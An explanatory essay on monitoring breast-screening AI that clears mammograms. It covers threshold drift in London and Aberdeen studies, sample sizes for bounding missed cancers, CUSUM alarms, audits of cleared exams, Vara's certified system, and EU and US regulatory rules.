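In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues tested Google's mammography AI at two National Health Service (NHS) screening services in London. The AI acted as a second reader, flagging women for recall if their exams scored above a threshold. The researchers had set a threshold for each service using exams from 2016. From late 2023, the AI scored new exams without affecting anyone's care. After about two weeks, it was flagging far too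 many women for recall, and the researchers raised both thresholds.

| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AI still ranked the exams well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 on both the old exams and the new ones. So the threshold had failed, not the model. The scores had drifted upwards, and a threshold from 2016 now flagged many more healthy women.

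But the new exams included only 73 cancers, all diagnosed within about three months, so the ranking figure of 0.98 can't show whether the AI had become worse at finding cancers that radiologists overlook. It also provides little information about the lowest scores, the ones that matter for clearing exams.

The adjustment only partly worked. The researchers wanted the AI to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader. Service 1 just met that target, but at Service 2 the gap was still 5.3 points. The researchers had only about 1,400 and 2,300 exams for choosing the new thresholds, and recall rates varied a lot from week to week.

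Scanners probably explain part of the drift. Among the older exams, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The human readers had also become less likely to recall healthy women since 2016, especially at Service 2, which widened the gap between them and the AI.

A badly set threshold can use up much of the time that AI is supposed to save. Kelly and colleagues simulated the AI as second reader on the older exams, where it recalled 6.5% of women. Total reading time fell by 32%, even though arbitration reads, which settle disagreements, rose by 60%. They counted each arbitration as five ordinary reads, and on that basis the net saving was about 74 reads per 100 women. If the AI had recalled 12.3% of women, and radiologists had disagreed with nearly all of the extra recalls, arbitration would have taken another 29 reads per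 100 women, or about two fifths of the saving.

A service in Aberdeen had a milder version of the problem with a different AI. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the supplier recommended recalibrating before the study began, but there wasn't time to do so and get approvals. The service reused thresholds from an earlier study at the same site, and the AI flagged 14.6% of exams instead of 13.0%. An update to the scanner software may have caused the increase. The service then paused all changes to its scanners until the study ended, which a permanent programme could not do.

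In both places the scores drifted upwards. Where the AI clears exams that score below a threshold, that would send more exams to radiologists, who would soon complain. A downward drift is more dangerous because the AI would clear more exams, including more with cancer, and the first sign would be a lighter workload.

The simplest fix is to move the threshold until the AI clears the same share of exams as before. This works if only the scanner has changed. But if a mobile unit moves to a district where many women have missed earlier screening rounds, cancer prevalence might be 12 per 1,000 instead of 6. If the AI still clears 60% of exams, those exams will contain roughly twice as many cancers.

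### How many cleared exams are enough?

Suppose a site checks n cleared exams and finds no missed cancers. If the true rate of missed cancers were r, the chance of finding none would be (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is

r = 3/n

To show that the miss rate is below 0.4 per 1,000, the site needs 3/0.0004 = 7,500 cleared exams with no misses. If the AI clears 60% of exams, the site must screen 12,500 women to get that many.

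A good system will often fail this test. The AI in the invented round misses one cancer per 6,000 cleared exams, well below the limit, yet it has only a 29% chance of getting through 7,500 exams without a miss. A site can allow a few misses, but it then needs more exams to show that the miss rate is below the limit.

| Misses allowed | Cleared exams needed | Chance that the invented AI passes |
|---|---|---|
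| 0 | 7,500 | 29% |
| 1 | 11,900 | 41% |
| 3 | 19,400 | 60% |
| 7 | 32,900 | 81% |

The test in the last row requires screening about 55,000 women, which would take more than two years at a service that sees 25,000 a year. The test also checks only the average risk. To get 7,500 exams without a miss from the riskiest tenth alone, the site would need 75,000 cleared exams. It would need the same number to check a group of patients who make up a tenth of those cleared, such as women with very dense breasts.

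Kelly and colleagues reach similar numbers for a different question. To compare the AI's sensitivity with a reader's to within 5 percentage points, they estimate that each group of patients needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 exams. The exam estimate may be too low, because at the screening detection rate in their own data, finding that many cancers would take 20,000 to 26,000 exams.

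Most new sites will have to rely on evidence from sites that already use the same software, because few could collect this much alone. The results for the two Hologic machines show the risk of relying on that evidence entirely.

### Waiting for the outcomes

Counting misses also requires knowing which women had cancer. Britain screens women every three years, and Kelly and colleagues followed the women in their study for 39 months to allow for late appointments. Of the 2,001 cancers in their older data, radiologists found 876 at the original screen. Another 336 appeared between screens, and 789 were found only at the next screen. A British service that began clearing exams in January 2027 would not have full results for the first women screened until April 2030.

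An exam's outcome isn't fully known until more than three years later, and by then the site might have new scanners and new software. A site therefore has to choose between old exams with good outcome data and recent exams with poor outcome data. The London thresholds came from old exams.

Long follow-up also picks up cancers that nobody could have seen on the original image, including some that had not yet formed. Nearly 10 cancers per 1,000 women appeared after the original screen. The rate would be lower among women with low scores, but Bernstein and colleagues still counted 1.2 per 1,000 cleared exams after one year. Comparing such figures directly with a limit of 0.4 would lead a site to rule out any clearing by AI. The site should instead compare cleared women with similar women whose exams radiologists read, ideally assigned at random. The difference between the two groups is the number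 of cancers missed because the AI cleared exams.

### Faster signals

Recall rates are available much sooner. Service 1 needed only 1,358 exams to show that an AI recall rate of 11.3% was far too high. Those exams probably contained about ten cancers, which is too few to give a useful estimate of how many cancers the AI misses.

The AI's scores arrive even sooner. In London, the AI typically finished reading an exam 18 minutes after the mammogram, while the first radiologist took two days. A programme could therefore check each evening what share of that day's exams scored below the clearing threshold.

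One way to tell a real change from a chance fluctuation is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they become too large to ignore. Suppose the AI normally clears 60% of exams, and let x be the percentage it clears today. The running total is

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − 62)

and the programme investigates if S goes above 8. On a normal day, x is around 60 and the total stays near zero. If the scores drift down and the AI starts clearing 65%, the total rises by about 3 a day. With 400 women a day, the programme would notice in three or four days, while chance alone would cause a false alarm only about once in four years. Real populations vary more than chance alone would predict, so false alarms would be more common in practice. *AIM-CU*, a free software tool for monitoring medical AI, calculates suitable settings from the false-alarm rate a hospital will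 accept, and estimates how long a given change would take to detect.

None of this measures missed cancers directly. Suppose a software fault gives very low scores to ten of the 59 deferred cancers in the invented round, so the AI clears them and defers ten healthy exams instead. The AI still clears 6,000 exams and the recall rate hardly changes, but the number of missed cancers rises from 1 to 11.

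The number of cancers found would fall in that case, but the fall would take time to detect. A programme can reliably detect a drop of a fifth only over a period in which it would normally find about 140 cancers, which is roughly a year if it screens 25,000 women annually.

Other checks can catch some of these faults earlier. After every software update, a site can rerun old exams with known cancers and see whether any now fall below the threshold. This would not detect a problem with a new scanner. For that, the Aberdeen researchers suggest imaging realistic breast phantoms (artificial breasts made for testing). Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) proposes an "ensemble monitoring model", which uses several models to estimate how uncertain an AI's individual predictions are without waiting for outcomes. The developers demonstrated it on software that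 detects bleeding in the brain. If the monitoring models make the same mistakes as the AI, though, the method will miss them.

Sometimes the fault lies outside the AI. In Aberdeen, 29% of women's images never reached the AI because of a coding error in an older computer system. If a programme treats every exam without a score as deferred, such a failure only adds to clinicians' reading time.

### Reading a sample of cleared exams

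The most direct check is for radiologists to read a random sample of the exams the AI cleared. In the invented round, a 5% audit would cover 300 of the 6,000 cleared exams and have a one in 20 chance of including the missed cancer. At that rate, a programme would have to screen 250,000 women and clear 150,000 exams to build up a sample of 7,500.

The audit's burden is modest. One radiologist could read 7,500 exams in 52 hours at the 25 seconds per read that Kelly and colleagues assumed, or in 150 hours at the slower pace assumed in MASAI. Clearing 150,000 exams saves 300,000 readings under double reading, so the audit would use up 2.5% of the saving. If radiologists recalled 1.2% of the audited women, the audit would also produce about 90 false recalls, which at the earlier valuation are as bad as losing 4,500 reads. The main drawback is that a small programme would have to wait a long time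 for an answer.

The auditors will miss some cancers too. If they catch 80%, a true rate of 0.4 per 1,000 will look like 0.32, so the programme should use 0.32 as its limit. It then needs about 9,400 audited exams with no cancers found, up from 7,500. In the first part of MASAI, radiologists found 6 cancers among 30,464 low-scoring exams, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.39 per 1,000. That result would meet a limit of 0.4 but not one of 0.32.

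Auditors find more missed cancers when they sample the riskier exams more heavily. If the riskiest 600 of the 6,000 cleared exams contain half of the missed cancers on average, reading 200 of those and 100 of the others would find about 18% of the detectable misses. Reading 300 at random would find 5%. The auditors then have to weight each cancer according to how likely they were to select its exam. They should still sample the exams with the very lowest scores, because a fault like the one with the ten cancers could give a cancer a very low score.

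Radiologists shouldn't know which exams are part of the audit. Weak evidence from PRAIM suggests that some radiologists were less careful with exams tagged as normal, and the same could happen with exams marked as cleared. Mixing the audited exams into the ordinary reading list would avoid this.

This evidence is easiest to collect before the AI starts clearing exams, because radiologists still read them all and no extra reading is needed. The AI can score exams silently, as it did in London, and the site can count the cancers that radiologists find among the exams the AI would have cleared. The site could do the same whenever it installs a new scanner, by having radiologists read all exams from that machine until it has checked the threshold.

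### Vara's certificate

Vara (2026) announced the European certificate for its mammogram-clearing AI on 2 September. The certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, and at least one radiologist still reads every exam the AI does not clear. The product is Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk.

Vara says that a monitoring system called ATMON, and not the AI model alone, made the certificate possible. According to the company, ATMON sets each site's threshold and tracks changes in scanners, the state of the system and daily performance. If these signals move outside "defined limits", the site goes back to full reading by radiologists. In a longer post, chief executive Jonas Muff says ATMON also tracks cancer detection and recall rates.

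These are sensible things to monitor, and the scanner check might have caught the London problem. But neither document gives a figure for any of the limits, for how long a signal must stay outside them before clearing stops, or for how many missed cancers the system is designed to tolerate. An outsider therefore can't work out how many women with cancer the AI might clear before ATMON intervened. The Next Web reports that Vara has not named the notified body, the independent organisation that assessed the product.

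The company presents PRAIM as an important part of its evidence. But PRAIM tested a different mode of use, in which two radiologists read every exam, and its results for clearing came from a recalculation. The certificate may rest on more relevant unpublished evidence. A screening programme should ask to see that evidence, along with the limits.

A company with many customers can find some faults much faster than a single site. Vara's announcement mentions more than 250,000 screenings a month, although The Next Web found a figure of 150,000 elsewhere on Vara's website. Even at the lower figure and 6 cancers per 1,000 women, its customers' exams would contain about 900 cancers a month. A software fault that affected every customer could show up within weeks, but a fault at one small site would not show up in the total, so the company also has to monitor each site separately.

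Returning a site to full reading is safe only if there are enough radiologists to do it. In the hypothetical round, the switch would immediately raise the workload from 8,000 readings to 20,000. A programme that had cut its staff to match the lower workload could not handle the extra readings itself. It needs an agreement with outside readers before it starts clearing exams, and it should practise the switch.

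Vara's *The Difference is in the Data* says the company can tailor its algorithm to favour sensitivity or specificity, and that it reviews performance with its partners every quarter. A manufacturer is well placed to work out which score corresponds to a given risk at a given site. But the choice of threshold also depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a read. That isn't a technical matter, so the programme should decide it and publish the answer.

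### What the law requires

Medical devices like Vara's count as high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks and autonomy. The people overseeing the system must be able to detect unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, override any result and stop the system safely.

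Article 14 does not appear to require a clinician to look at every exam. Only certain systems that identify people from a distance by their face or other physical features need at least two people to confirm each result separately. For mammograms, a monitor that can stop the clearing, with staff who understand it, could therefore be enough. But the right to override a result means little for a cleared exam unless somebody has a reason to look at it. Audits would at least ensure that somebody looks at some of these exams.

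These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. The amended *Article 113* applies them from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices are among them. Some reports that ATMON already meets the Act's oversight requirement are therefore premature. Until August 2028, the main EU law on such systems is the Medical Device Regulation, under which Vara obtained its certificate.

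Two provisions could weaken the effect of the 2028 date. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission can limit specific duties in the AI Act where product law already gives equivalent protection. According to a timeline by SAIG, high-risk systems in service before the date generally don't have to comply at once unless they change substantially, though those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. If a new threshold counts as a substantial change, a system that adjusts its own threshold could have to comply sooner.

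In the US, what a hospital may do with an AI depends on the use that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which reads retinal images without a clinician, through its De Novo route for new kinds of device. Other products have much narrower permission. For example, BraveCX flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs, but it does not reorder the reading list or remove cases from it, according to a summary published by Innolitics. A hospital that used such software to leave X-rays unread would be exceeding the software's intended use, however accurate it was.

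Article 14 also does not settle who is liable when a cleared woman turns out to have had cancer. That depends on national negligence law and product liability law, and probably on why the AI missed the cancer. If a software update caused the miss, the manufacturer is the obvious defendant. If the hospital installed a new scanner without telling the manufacturer, or ignored an alarm, the hospital's defence is much weaker. The programme needs to record the score, threshold, software version and scanner for every cleared exam to tell these cases apart.

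The hardest case is a cancer missed through no one's fault. A programme that clears exams at a rate of one missed cancer per 6,000 has accepted in advance that some women will be harmed. A court might find that the software worked as intended, which could leave those women with no one to sue. The programme could promise compensation without proof of fault, as many countries do for rare vaccine injuries. If it has measured its miss rate properly, it can also estimate the cost.
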